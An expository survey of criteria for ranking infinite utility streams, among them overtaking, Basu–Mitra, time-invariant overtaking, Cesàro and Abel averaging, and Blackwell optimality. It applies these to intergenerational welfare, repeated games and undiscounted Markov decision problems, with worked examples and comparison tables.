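- x = (1, 3/2, 1/3, 7/4, 1/5, 11/6, ...)
- y = (3/2, 7/4, 1, 11/6, 1/3, 15/8, ...)

In x, the entries at odd dates are 1, 1/3, 1/5, and so on, falling towards 0. Those at even dates are 3/2, 7/4, 11/6, and so on, rising towards 2. In y, each generation receives the smallest value from x that is higher than the one it receives in x. The two streams contain the same values, each once, yet every generation is better off in y.

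### Delay and stationarity

A more modest proposal is to call just a and (0, a) equally good. Even this is too much for a criterion that satisfies Strong Pareto and stationarity:

1. Suppose a is as good as (0, a).
2. By stationarity, putting a 0 in front of both makes (0, a) as good as (0, 0, a).
3. By transitivity, a is as good as (0, 0, a).
4. But a is (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 0, a) is (0, 0, 1, 0, ...), so by Strong Pareto a is better.

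The same steps rule out a preference for (0, a). If (0, a) were better than a, then by stationarity (0, 0, a) would be better still, but by Strong Pareto it is worse than a. A criterion with both properties must therefore prefer a to (0, a) or leave them unranked, and a complete criterion must prefer a. Koopmans's framework also used continuity and independence to derive impatience, but for the alternating stream, completeness, stationarity and Strong Pareto are enough.

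With compensation c during the wait, the steps imply that the stream a is as good as (c, c, a). If finite anonymity and additivity also hold, this is possible only for c = ½. The Compensation Principle behind limit-discounted utilitarianism concerns this kind of compensation.

Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2008), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, use the same two streams to argue that both obvious rankings are problematic. Ranking them as equal violates stationarity. Preferring a, as overtaking does, makes the ranking depend on the order of the dates. Swapping each odd date with the following even date in both streams turns a into (0, a) and (0, a) into a, so overtaking then prefers the stream that was originally (0, a).

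### Rearranging within blocks

One response is to accept the tie and give up stationarity. In 1997 Lauwers proposed *fixed-step anonymity*, which allows infinitely many swaps as long as they stay within successive blocks of some fixed length. With blocks of two, swapping the entries in every block turns a into (0, a), so the two are equally good.

This is compatible with Strong Pareto, because rearranging a block leaves its total unchanged, whereas a stream that is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere has a larger total in some block. In 2007, Tapan Mitra and Kaushik Basu studied which rearrangements are compatible with Strong Pareto in general. Repeating the rearrangement must eventually bring every entry back to where it started. If applying it once made some generation better off and none worse off, repeating it could never undo that gain, so that generation could not get its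 original entry back. The rearrangement that turned a into (1, 1, 1, 0, ...) lacks this property, because repeating it never brings the zeros back to where they started.

Fleurbaey and Michel built a criterion that fits this condition. It compares running totals only at the end of each block. Stream u is at least as good as v if, for some block length k, u's total is at least as large as v's at dates k, 2k, 3k, and so on. With k = 2 this is the two-year accounting from the discussion of overtaking, so (c, a) is better than a for every positive c.

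That ranking depends on always starting the first block at date 1. Consider two plans:

- p = (0, ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)
- q = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

At every even date p's total is ahead by ½, so p is better. A year later, p has (½, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) left and q has (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). If the planner counts blocks from her new present, q is ahead by ½ at every even date, and she wants to switch plans although nothing unexpected has happened. She can avoid this by keeping the old blocks, but then her choices will always depend on the year in which somebody first drew up the plan, which is awkward for a criterion meant to ignore dates.

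### Ranking fewer pairs

The other response is to keep stationarity and leave a and (0, a) unranked. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Utilitarianism for Infinite Utility Streams*, proposed a criterion that does this, and published the final version in 2007. It ranks u at least as high as v if there is some date T such that

- u's total up to T is at least v's, and
- after T, u is at least as high as v at every date.

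Lauwers illustrates it with three streams that all settle at 0.5. In the first, the first 3,001 generations have 0.3 each. In the second, the first 2,000 have 0.2 each. In the third, the first 1,000 have 0.1 each and the next 1,000 have 0.3 each. The total shortfalls from 0.5 are 600.2, 600 and 600. The criterion therefore ranks the second and third streams equal and the first slightly lower, even though the worst-off generations in the first stream have more than those in the other two.

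Basu and Mitra derive the criterion from Strong Pareto, finite anonymity and a restricted form of additivity that applies only to streams that agree from some date on. Every criterion that satisfies these three conditions makes all the rankings this one makes. Overtaking also makes them, but it adds many more, which Brock derived from a further axiom about long horizons.

Basu and Mitra compare their criterion with overtaking, which they describe as more restrictive. Their narrower criterion is attractive because anyone who accepts the three conditions must accept all its rankings. It does not rank a above (0, a), which seems reasonable because that preference depends on the order in which the planner counts the years. The criterion also satisfies stationarity, and its rankings stay the same when the dates of both streams are rearranged in the same way, even if infinitely many dates move.

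But Basu and Mitra's criterion also fails to rank some pairs of streams for which the order of dates doesn't matter. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2010), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, compare (1, ½, ¼, ⅛, ...) with (−1, 1, ½, ¼, ...). If we choose the first stream, the first generation gains 2 and all later generations lose 1 in total. Any utilitarian should choose it, whatever the order of counting. The criterion does not rank the pair, because every later generation is worse off under the first stream.

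Asheim and colleagues' own criterion, *time-invariant overtaking*, fills this gap. Overtaking compares totals over the first T dates, while this criterion compares them over finite groups of any dates. It ranks u at least as high as v if u's total is at least as large as v's over some finite group of dates and over every larger finite group containing it. So u is better if finitely many of those who gain from it gain more in total than any finite number of the others lose. In the example, the first generation gains 2 and the losses never add up to more than 1, so the first stream is better. The same method works with rules other than addition, such as *leximin*, which compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off, and so on.

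The four criteria treat the main examples differently:

| | Basu–Mitra | Time-invariant overtaking | Overtaking | Fixed-step criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | unranked | unranked | first better | equal |
| The same, with a million added to the first entry of the first stream | unranked | unranked | first better | first better |
| (1, ½, ¼, ...) against (−1, 1, ½, ...) | unranked | first better | first better | first better |
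| Satisfies stationarity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ranking survives any rearrangement applied to both streams | yes | yes | no | no |

The second row will seem wrong to many people. A million extra units for one generation do not outweigh a one-period delay, because infinitely many generations lose a unit each, and some finite group of them loses more than a million in total. This holds even though infinitely many others gain a unit each. For the same reason, no compensation, however large, makes (c, a) better than a.

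Asheim and colleagues can defend leaving some pairs of streams unranked with a theorem. Whenever their criterion does not rank two streams, u and v, some rearrangement of the dates puts u's running total ahead at every date, and another puts v's ahead at every date. In the first two rows of the earlier table, counting more winners early favours one plan, and counting more losers early favours the other. Any rule based on running totals that ranks such a pair must therefore depend on the order of the dates. Whether that is a fault depends on what the entries stand for. People within a generation have no natural order. Generations follow one another in time, but Asheim and colleagues argue that if generations count equally, the order in which a planner counts them should not matter.

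Like overtaking, their criterion still ranks (1, ½, ¼, ...) above its postponement (0, 1, ½, ¼, ...), although both add up to 2. This is because the first generation gains 1 from avoiding the delay, while any finite number of later generations lose less than 1 in total. In 2004 Lauwers and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne proposed calling two streams equal whenever the gains and losses both have finite totals and cancel exactly. Asheim and colleagues chose not to adopt this principle because they wanted a criterion that narrows down the best available plans, and replacing a strict ranking with a tie can only leave more plans to choose from. They also saw no clear way to extend the principle to rules such as leximin.

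## Long-run averages, Cesàro sums and Abel sums

When the compensation c lies between 0 and 1, the alternating stream and its postponement keep overtaking each other, so comparing them at any one horizon doesn't settle which is better. Averaging smooths out these fluctuations, but a planner can average either the entries of each stream or one stream's lead over the other, and the two averages produce very different rankings.

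### Averaging the entries

The *long-run average* of a stream is the limit of (u₁ + ... + u_T)/T as T increases. It is 2 for (2, 2, 2, ...) and ½ for the alternating stream a. Ranking streams by this number satisfies finite anonymity and stationarity, and is complete on streams that have a long-run average.

The long-run average ignores any finite gain. Adding a million to the first entry of (1, 1, 1, ...) raises the average over T periods by 1,000,000/T, which tends to zero. The improved stream therefore ranks equal to the original, which violates Strong Pareto. Even infinitely many gains can leave the long-run average unchanged. If generations 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on each gain a unit, only 20 of the first million generations gain anything, and the proportion keeps falling toward zero. The average gain also tends to zero if every generation t gains 1/t.

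The long-run average is also no help in evaluating delay. Both a and (c, a) average ½ for any c, even a loss of a million for the first generation. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) calls the long-run average "unselective" and overtaking "overselective", because too many options count as best under the long-run average and sometimes none do under overtaking.

Some bounded streams have no long-run average. One example is a stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. Its running average rises to about ⅔ by the end of each block of 1s and falls to about ⅓ by the end of each block of 0s, so it never converges.

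### Averaging the leads

The average-overtaking criterion averages u's lead over v across the first T dates. The limit of this average is the *Cesàro sum* of the differences between the streams. A million extra for the first generation creates a lead of a million at every date, so the average lead is also a million. More generally, if u is never lower than v and is higher by g at some date, its lead is at least g from then on. Its average lead is therefore at least g in the limit, so the criterion satisfies strong Pareto.

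| Streams compared | Difference in long-run averages | Cesàro sum (average lead) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) | 1 | infinite |
| (1,000,001, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 0 | ½ |
| (1, ½, ¼, ...) and (0, 1, ½, ¼, ...) | 0 | 0 |

The columns are related because the average difference between the entries up to T is the lead at T divided by T. If u has the higher long-run average, its lead grows without limit, and so does its average lead. The Cesàro sum of the differences can be finite only if their long-run average is zero. Averaging the leads therefore keeps every strict ranking given by the long-run average and also separates many of the streams that the long-run average ranks as equal.

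It also ranks the zigzagging pair from the opening section, (1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, ...). The first stream's average lead falls without bound, so the second stream is better.

For a against (c, a), the lead alternates between 1 − c and −c, so its average tends to ½ − c. The two streams are equally good at c = ½, the original is better for any smaller c, and the postponed stream is better for any larger c. More generally, if u has a long-run average, its lead over (c, u) is u_T − c, so the average lead tends to the long-run average of u minus c. The long-run average is therefore exactly the loss from a one-period delay without compensation, which is how Jonsson and Voorneveld interpret it, although it is a poor measure of a whole stream's value.

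### Discounting less and less

The *Abel sum* comes from discounting. Discount the differences between two streams with a factor δ, add them up, and let δ tend to 1. For the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., the discounted sum is

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + ... = 1/(1 + δ),

which is about 0.526 for δ = 0.9, 0.5025 for δ = 0.99 and 0.50025 for δ = 0.999. The Abel sum is ½. The Cesàro method gives the same answer, since the partial sums are 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and their averages are 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, .... *Sums and averages* (2010) gives a general formula: the series 1 + z + z² + ... has the Abel sum 1/(1 − z) for every number z of absolute value 1 other than 1 itself, and z = −1 is the case above.

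The discounted difference between a and (c, a) is 1/(1 + δ) − c, which tends to ½ − c as δ approaches 1, so the Abel sum is again ½ − c. The compensation a discounting planner demands therefore falls towards ½ as she becomes more patient.

Abel's method sometimes works where Cesàro's fails. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... has a discounted sum of 1/(1 + δ)², which tends to ¼ as δ approaches 1. Its partial sums are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, ..., and their averages alternate between 0 and numbers that approach ½, so there is no Cesàro sum.

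Inserting zeros into a series can change the value that both methods give it, although it never changes an ordinary sum. If we insert a 0 after every 1 in the alternating series, it becomes 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + .... The partial sums are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ..., and both methods give ⅔ instead of ½. This series compares the stream (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...), and the first stream's running total is ahead two-thirds of the time. The value therefore depends on the fraction of time that one stream is ahead, and anyone who thinks that dates have no importance in themselves can reasonably ask why it should.

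### Why the two methods usually agree

By Abel's theorem, a series that converges has an Abel sum equal to its ordinary sum. The converse needs an extra assumption. *A note on the finitization of Abelian and Tauberian theorems* (2019) states Tauber's original one, that the nth term shrinks faster than 1/n.

In 1880 Georg Frobenius proved the corresponding result for averages. If a series has a Cesàro sum, it also has an Abel sum, and the two are equal. To see why, take any sequence w₁, w₂, w₃, ... and compare its ordinary averages with its *discounted average*,

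(1 − δ)(w₁ + δw₂ + δ²w₃ + ...).

The weights add up to 1, so this is an average. If the w's are the leads of one stream over another, their discounted average equals the discounted sum of the differences between the streams. The Cesàro sum of these differences is the limit of the ordinary averages of the leads, and the Abel sum is the limit of their discounted averages.

Let M_T be the ordinary average of the first T terms. Rearranging the discounted average turns it into

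(1 − δ)²(M₁ + 2δM₂ + 3δ²M₃ + ...),

which is itself a weighted average of M₁, M₂, M₃, .... As δ approaches 1, the weight moves to later and later dates. The first hundred of these averages together get about 27 per cent of the weight at δ = 0.99 but only about 0.5 per cent at δ = 0.999. If the later averages all lie close to some number, the discounted average must therefore end up close to it too.

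When the ordinary averages fluctuate instead of settling down, the same argument keeps the discounted averages inside their range:

lower limit of ordinary averages ≤ lower limit of discounted averages ≤ upper limit of discounted averages ≤ upper limit of ordinary averages.

Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, state this chain for any sequence bounded above or below. They also cite the converse of Frobenius's theorem, proved by G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood: if the discounted averages of such a sequence converge, its ordinary averages converge to the same number. This converse does not apply to 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... because the partial sums of that series are unbounded in both directions.

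For bounded streams, the long-run average exists exactly when the discounted average has a limit, and the two are equal. The methods can give different results only for streams on which both averages keep fluctuating.

### The factorial-block stream

The ordinary and discounted averages of the same stream can fluctuate by very different amounts. In the stream with doubling blocks, the ordinary averages move between about ⅓ and ⅔, while the discounted averages eventually move only between about 0.497 and 0.503.

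Bishop and colleagues found a stream, w, for which the two methods give the same upper limit but different lower limits. The stream is 0 from date k! up to, but not including, date 2k!, for every k, and 1 at all other dates, where k! is 1 × 2 × ... × k. For example, it is 0 from date 24 to date 47, 1 from 48 to 119, and 0 again from 120 to 239.

Each block of 0s is as long as everything before it. Factorials grow so fast that the earlier blocks of 0s make up only a small share of the preceding terms, so nearly all of those terms are 1. Just before date 100!, the average is about 0.99. By the end of the block that starts there, it has fallen to about 0.495. The ordinary averages have a lower limit of ½ and an upper limit of 1.

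The discounted average cannot fall as far. Suppose a block of 0s runs from date N to date 2N, and write x for δ^N. Discounting gives a weight of about 1 − x to the dates before the block, x − x² to the block and x² to the dates after it. The weight on the block is largest when x = ½, where it equals ¼. Half the weight is then on the 1s before the block and a quarter is on the dates after it, where the run of 1s is so long that the next block of 0s hardly matters. The lower limit is therefore ¾. The upper limit is still 1, because the runs of 1s become so long relative to their starting dates that almost all the weight can fall inside one of them.

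The methods differ because an ordinary average stops abruptly. A planner can end it at the last 0 before the stream recovers, where the average looks worst, and ignore everything after it. Discounting reduces the weights gradually, so it always counts some of the recovery.

The gap affects rankings. Postponing w by one period with a compensation of 0.6 gives the original a lead of w_T − 0.6. The discounted average of this lead eventually stays above 0.1, so the original is better by that method. The ordinary average keeps moving between about −0.1 and 0.4, so it does not rank the pair. With a compensation of 0.9, neither method ranks the pair.

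### Axioms for the long-run average

The long-run average still has a defender. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, the revised version of *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams*, wants a ranking that is complete, continuous and impartial. By Diamond's theorem, that is incompatible with Strong Pareto, so he weakens the Pareto condition. On the set of bounded streams that have a long-run average, he shows that ranking by this average is the only complete ranking that satisfies five axioms:

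- *Uniform Pareto*: a stream is better if every generation gains at least some fixed positive amount.
- *Finite anonymity*.
- *Continuity*, in Diamond's sense.
- *One-generation additivity*: adding the same amount to the same generation in both streams does not change their ranking.
- *Mean consistency*: for each T, replace everything after T in each stream with the average of that stream's first T entries. If the altered u is at least as good as the altered v for every T from some time on, then u is at least as good as v.

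As in the argument for running totals, anonymity and one-generation additivity make transfers between two generations neutral. If u has a higher average than v up to T, transfers among v's first T entries can make each one lower than the corresponding entry of u by the same amount. After the alteration, v is also lower than u by that amount at every later date, so uniform Pareto ranks u higher. Mean consistency extends the ranking to the original streams, and continuity covers streams with equal averages.

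The result relies heavily on mean consistency, which fills in each stream's future by extrapolating from its past. Nakamura admits that this is open to criticism, but points out that Brock's approach to overtaking, which gave both streams the same continuation, would be useless here. A criterion that ignores finite changes treats any two streams with a common continuation as equal, so an axiom like Brock's would force it to treat all streams as equal. Ranking streams by the greatest lower bound of their entries also satisfies mean consistency, so the axiom does not simply assume the conclusion.

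A second set of axioms leads to the same ranking. It requires anonymity and additivity only for periodic streams, and it replaces the values after an opening segment with endless repetitions of that segment instead of with the segment's average.

On the set of all bounded streams, the axioms no longer determine a unique ranking. The lower and upper limits of the discounted average each satisfy both sets of axioms, but the lower limit gives the factorial-block stream a value of ¾ and the upper limit gives it a value of 1. When Nakamura strengthens the first set to full additivity, a stream's value must lie between the lower and upper limits of its ordinary averages, which are ½ and 1 for this stream. His proof that fully additive rankings exist relies on the Axiom of Choice, and he leaves open whether any such proof must.

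Settling for uniform Pareto to get completeness means giving up a lot, because uniform Pareto allows a planner to treat a catastrophe that lasts a million years as no loss at all, provided the world eventually recovers.

### Repeated games

Game theorists had to choose between the same criteria when they studied games that the same players repeat forever. Each combination of strategies gives every player an endless stream of payoffs. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can get a better stream by changing only her own strategy, so the set of equilibria depends on the criterion used to compare streams.

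In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 2, and the other gets −1. Suppose both players' strategy is to cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect forever. Defecting immediately changes a player's stream from (1, 1, 1, ...) to (2, 0, 0, ...), which is worse by the long-run average and by overtaking, but worse by discounting only if the discount factor δ is above ½.

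The criteria differ more sharply over punishments that end. Suppose a player can gain 3 by cheating, and her opponent responds with two rounds of punishment that lower the cheat's payoff by 2 a round and the punisher's by 1 a round. Under the long-run average, punishing doesn't lower the punisher's payoff, because a finite loss vanishes in the average, so the threat is credible. Under overtaking, a punisher who skips both rounds stays 2 ahead of one who carries them out. The threat works only if skipping would bring the punisher a large enough penalty, which somebody must also be willing to impose. Discounting creates the same problem.

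In a *perfect equilibrium*, players would want to carry out their strategies, including their threats, after any history. Rubinstein studied Nash and perfect equilibria for players who use overtaking in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (1979). In *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (1980), he examined *strong* equilibria, which no group of players can profitably abandon together. If players use long-run averages and groups cannot coordinate their randomising, requiring perfection does not change the set of payoffs that strong equilibria can reach. He also gave an example in which perfection matters when players use overtaking.

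Discounting has a different weakness, since an equilibrium may depend on the exact discount factor. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) require the players' strategies to remain an equilibrium for all sufficiently high discount factors. This keeps every round relevant without assuming that any player knows exactly how patient the others are. They adapted the idea from Blackwell's 1962 criterion for Markov decision problems.

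How much the requirement rules out depends on what players can observe. If they see each other's actions, a wide range of payoffs remains possible, and the requirement mainly rules out punishments in which the punishers have to randomise. A player randomises willingly only if her options are equally good, so if one option gives her less today, a future reward must make up the difference, and that reward has to be set for the exact discount factor.

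Randomising matters more when players see only a noisy public signal. In one example, the signal is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. One player's defection is hard to detect while the other cooperates, but it lowers the chance of a good signal from 0.8 to 0.1 while the other defects. Players can therefore detect each other's defections more easily if they occasionally defect themselves, and with a known discount factor this raises the payoffs they can reach. No such equilibrium survives when the same strategies must work for every high discount factor. Under that requirement, if each player sees only a private signal, and the two signals are independent given the players' actions, the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is that both defect forever.

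## Markov decision problems without discounting

In growth theory, the existence of a best path without discounting depends on the curvature of the utility function and the productivity of capital. By contrast, David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every Markov decision problem with finitely many states and actions has a single policy that is best for all discount factors close enough to 1. Game theorists later applied this idea to repeated games.

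*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) describes a system that is in one of finitely many *states* each day. An observer sees the state, picks one of finitely many *actions*, and receives a *reward* that depends on both. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This is a Markov decision problem (MDP). The system could be a production line, a fish stock or a patient.

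A *policy* is a rule for choosing every future action. Under a *stationary* policy, the action depends only on the current state, so an agent with 3 actions in each of 10 states has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 stationary policies. There are infinitely many policies in which the action also depends on the date or the system's history.

A policy and a starting state determine an expected reward for each future date. These expected rewards form a stream, so the criteria of the previous sections apply. A policy is optimal under a criterion if, from every starting state, its stream is at least as good as the stream of any other policy. Using expected rewards assumes that a sure reward of 1 is as good as a coin toss for 2 or nothing. If the agent dislikes risk, the rewards have to reflect that dislike.

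### Gain and bias

Suppose a machine earns 10 on a day when it works and nothing on a day when it is broken. A working machine breaks down overnight with probability 0.1, and the standard repair fixes a broken one overnight with probability 0.4. If the owner always uses the standard repair, the expected rewards are

- 10, 9, 8.5, 8.25, ... starting with a working machine, and
- 0, 4, 6, 7, ... starting with a broken one.

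Both streams approach 8, because in the long run the machine works on 80 per cent of days.

The *gain* of a policy is its long-run average reward, which is 8 here. The *bias* is the total amount by which the expected rewards exceed the gain. It is 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 4 for a working machine and −8 − 4 − 2 − ... = −16 for a broken one. The gain is the same from both states because the machine keeps moving between them. In problems with irreversible moves, the gain, like the bias, can depend on the starting state.

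For any stationary policy,

discounted value = gain/(1 − δ) + bias + remainder,

where the remainder tends to zero as δ tends to 1. The first term is the discounted value of receiving the gain every day. The other two are the discounted sum of the differences from the gain. At δ = 0.99, a working machine is worth 803.96, which is 800 from the gain, 4 from the bias and a remainder of −0.04.

Expected rewards do not always converge. For example, the stream (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) has a gain of 1, and its differences from the gain alternate between 1 and −1. These differences have no ordinary sum, so the bias is their Cesàro sum, ½.

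Subtracting the gain serves the same purpose as subtracting the golden-rule level in growth theory. In both cases the plain total is infinite, and measuring each period against a sustainable level gives a finite quantity to compare. Differences in bias correspond to Gale's prices. A working machine has a bias 20 higher than a broken one, so it is worth 20 more.

The owner can use this price to decide whether to change the policy. Suppose an emergency repair costs 5 and raises the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.6. The extra 0.2 chance of a working machine is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, so each emergency repair loses 1. If it cost 3, each repair would have a net benefit of 1, and always using it would raise the gain from 8 to about 8.14.

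Sladký (1974), in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, gives a general formula for this accounting. When every state has the same gain, the expected total reward of any policy over T days is

T × gain + starting bias − expected final bias − sum of losses,

where the gain, biases and losses all come from one stationary policy that serves as the standard. In the economy where savings of k become 2√k, total utility was initial savings minus final savings minus value losses, which has the same form. The golden-rule level is the best level that an economy can sustain, however, whereas every policy has its own gain, including bad ones. The parallel is closest when the standard is a policy with the highest possible gain.

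### Blackwell's two criteria

Blackwell credited Ronald Howard with solving the discounted problem and found the undiscounted one "substantially more difficult". Blackwell treated the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted problems as the discount factor approaches 1.

A policy is *1-optimal* if, for every starting state and every other policy, the lower limit of its discounted value minus the other policy's is at least zero as δ tends to 1. This is the formula of limit-discounted utilitarianism, applied to expected rewards. Jonsson notes in the 2020 version of *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* that Blackwell called such policies nearly optimal, and that other authors use the terms 0-discount optimality and bias optimality.

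The expansion implies that if two stationary policies have different gains, the difference between their discounted values grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, and the policy with the higher gain is preferred. If their gains are equal, the difference tends to the difference between their biases. A 1-optimal stationary policy therefore has the highest gain and, among policies with that gain, the highest bias.

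A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if there is a threshold below 1 such that the policy is best for every discount factor δ between that threshold and 1. This is stricter than 1-optimality, which allows a policy to have a lower discounted value than another at high δ, as long as the shortfall tends to zero as δ approaches 1.

The difference between 1-optimality and Blackwell optimality matters to someone who wants to treat all dates equally. The discounted values of a single reward of 1 today and a single reward of 1 tomorrow differ by 1 − δ. This gap tends to zero as δ tends to 1, so both choices are 1-optimal. But the gap is positive for every δ below 1, so only taking the reward today is Blackwell optimal. Blackwell optimality thus breaks the tie in favour of the earlier reward, which violates finite anonymity. This is a fault if the entries of the stream are the welfare of different generations,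 but an advantage if the agent does discount, perhaps because the process might end, and knows only that the right factor is close to 1.

Sladký describes a series of criteria between the two. He divides the difference in discounted value by higher and higher powers of the interest rate (1 − δ)/δ before taking the limit, so that ever smaller differences count. Dividing once is enough to distinguish a reward today from the same reward tomorrow. In a problem with r states, a policy that is optimal at the r-th power is also optimal at every higher power, and is therefore Blackwell optimal.

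### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy exists

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a short proof, which starts from the fact that for any fixed δ below 1, some stationary policy has the highest discounted value from every starting state.

1. Under a stationary policy, the value of a state equals its reward plus δ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state.
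2. Solving these equations expresses each value as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. A working machine, for example, is worth (10 − 6δ)/((1 − δ)(1 − ½δ)).
3. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero for every δ or zero at only finitely many, so the two values can cross only finitely often.
4. There are finitely many stationary policies and finitely many states. Some discount factor below 1 therefore lies beyond every crossing.
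5. Take any stationary policy that is best for one δ beyond the last crossing. No other stationary policy can move ahead of it as δ rises further, so it remains best all the way to 1.

The conclusion also holds for policies that depend on the date or the history, because none of them does better than the best stationary policy at a given δ.

The discounted values of two options may cross more than once as the discount factor δ rises toward 1. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 4 now and 10 in two periods, while the second gives 13 in one period. The difference in discounted value is 4 − 13δ + 10δ², which is zero at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. An impatient agent (δ < 0.5) prefers the first option, a moderately patient one prefers the second, and a very patient one (δ > 0.8) prefers the first again. Testing only δ = 0.7 would therefore give the wrong ranking for a very patient agent.

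Bounded streams can keep crossing forever, as the factorial-block stream and its postponement with a compensation of 0.9 do, but stationary policies in finite problems never generate such streams. Jonsson explains that the expected rewards under a stationary policy are the sum of a repeating pattern and a part that shrinks exponentially. This is why discounting towards zero ranks every pair of streams that stationary policies generate.

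### Averaging the running totals

In 1966 Arthur Veinott proposed the average-overtaking criterion for undiscounted problems and conjectured that every finite problem has a stationary policy that is optimal under it. Denardo and Miller (1968) proved the conjecture in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*. Lippman (1969), in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, showed that in finite problems a policy is average-overtaking optimal if and only if it is 1-optimal.

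Quite generally, a policy that passes the averaging test is also 1-optimal, because the lower limit of ordinary averages is never above the lower limit of discounted averages. The converse is easy to prove for two stationary policies with the same gain, since both the average lead and the difference in discounted value tend to the difference between their biases.

Policies that change with the date are harder to analyse. Sladký measures the losses of an arbitrary policy against a best stationary one. To be 1-optimal, the arbitrary policy must never incur a loss of gain or bias, and the discounted average of a further, finer kind of loss must tend to zero. He uses the Hardy–Littlewood theorem to replace that discounted average with an ordinary one, which connects the condition to Veinott's criterion. He also extends Lippman's result to the whole series of stricter criteria, each corresponding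 to averaging the running totals one more time.

The two criteria select the same best policies, but they can still differ on other pairs of policies. Suppose a problem has one state and three actions, which give rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. An agent can produce the factorial-block stream, or its postponement with a compensation of 0.6, by varying the action with the date. Discounting towards zero ranks the original stream higher, while average overtaking does not rank the two. Both criteria rank taking the action with reward 1 every day highest, and it is far better than either stream.

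### Collecting now or waiting

Jonsson adapts an example from Denardo and Miller in which the main criteria give different answers. The agent makes a single choice, in the first period:

- *Collect* pays 2 and leads to a state that pays 0.
- *Wait* pays c and leads to a state that pays 2.

From then on, the system alternates between the state with reward 0 and the state with reward 2, whatever the agent does. Collecting produces (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), and waiting produces (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The first stream is the alternating stream with its entries doubled, and the second is the first postponed by one step, with c at the start.

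If c lies strictly between 0 and 2, the overtaking criterion again leaves the choices unranked, so no policy is overtaking optimal. The long-run average reward is 1 for either choice, so the average-reward criterion ranks them equally even if waiting yields a reward of a million.

The average lead of collecting over waiting tends to 1 − c. Collecting has a bias of ½ and waiting has a bias of c − ½, so the difference in bias is also 1 − c. Average overtaking therefore favours collecting when c is below 1 and waiting when c is above 1.

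With discounting, the value of collecting minus the value of waiting is

2/(1 + δ) − c,

which also tends to 1 − c. At c = 1 this equals (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is positive for every δ below 1 but tends to zero. Both choices are then 1-optimal, and only collecting is Blackwell optimal.

| Reward c for waiting | Overtaking | Average reward | Average overtaking and 1-optimality | Blackwell optimality |
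|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | collect | equal | collect | collect |
| between 0 and 1 | unranked | equal | collect | collect |
| exactly 1 | unranked | equal | equal | collect |
| between 1 and 2 | unranked | equal | wait | wait |
| 2 or more | wait | equal | wait | wait |

When c is between 1 and 2, the discounted values cross at δ = 2/c − 1, which is ⅓ for c = 1.5 but about 0.998 for c = 1.001. An agent with δ = 0.99 would therefore collect in the second case, although every sufficiently patient agent would wait. A fixed discount factor high enough for one problem may be too low for a nearly identical one.

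### When no policy overtakes the rest

The example relies on rewards that alternate forever, but an overtaking optimal policy may not exist even when chance gradually smooths out the cycle. Nowak and Vega-Amaya (1999), in *A counterexample on overtaking optimality*, report that Brown had already constructed a problem without cycles in which no policy is overtaking optimal. In Brown's problem, one stationary policy still overtakes all other stationary policies in a strong sense. Nowak and Vega-Amaya found a problem in which no stationary policy overtakes all the others in this sense, although the state probabilities converge exponentially fast.

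A small change to the previous example shows how such a failure can happen. Suppose that after the first period the system switches between its two states with probability ¾ each day, instead of with certainty. Expected rewards now approach 1 whichever choice the agent makes, and the lead from collecting converges to ⅔ − c. If c = ⅔, the lead is 4/3, −⅔, ⅓, −⅙, ..., which shrinks to zero but changes sign every day. Overtaking therefore does not rank the choices, while catching up ranks them as equal. This failure occurs only when c = ⅔, so it is much milder than the failure caused by a permanent cycle, which leaves the choices unranked for a whole range of c.

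Another remedy is to use a weaker optimality criterion. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, call a policy *sporadically overtaking optimal* if no rival has a strictly higher total at every sufficiently long horizon. They prove that in finite deterministic problems every Blackwell-optimal policy has this property, so there is always a stationary policy that has it, but with random transitions there may be none.

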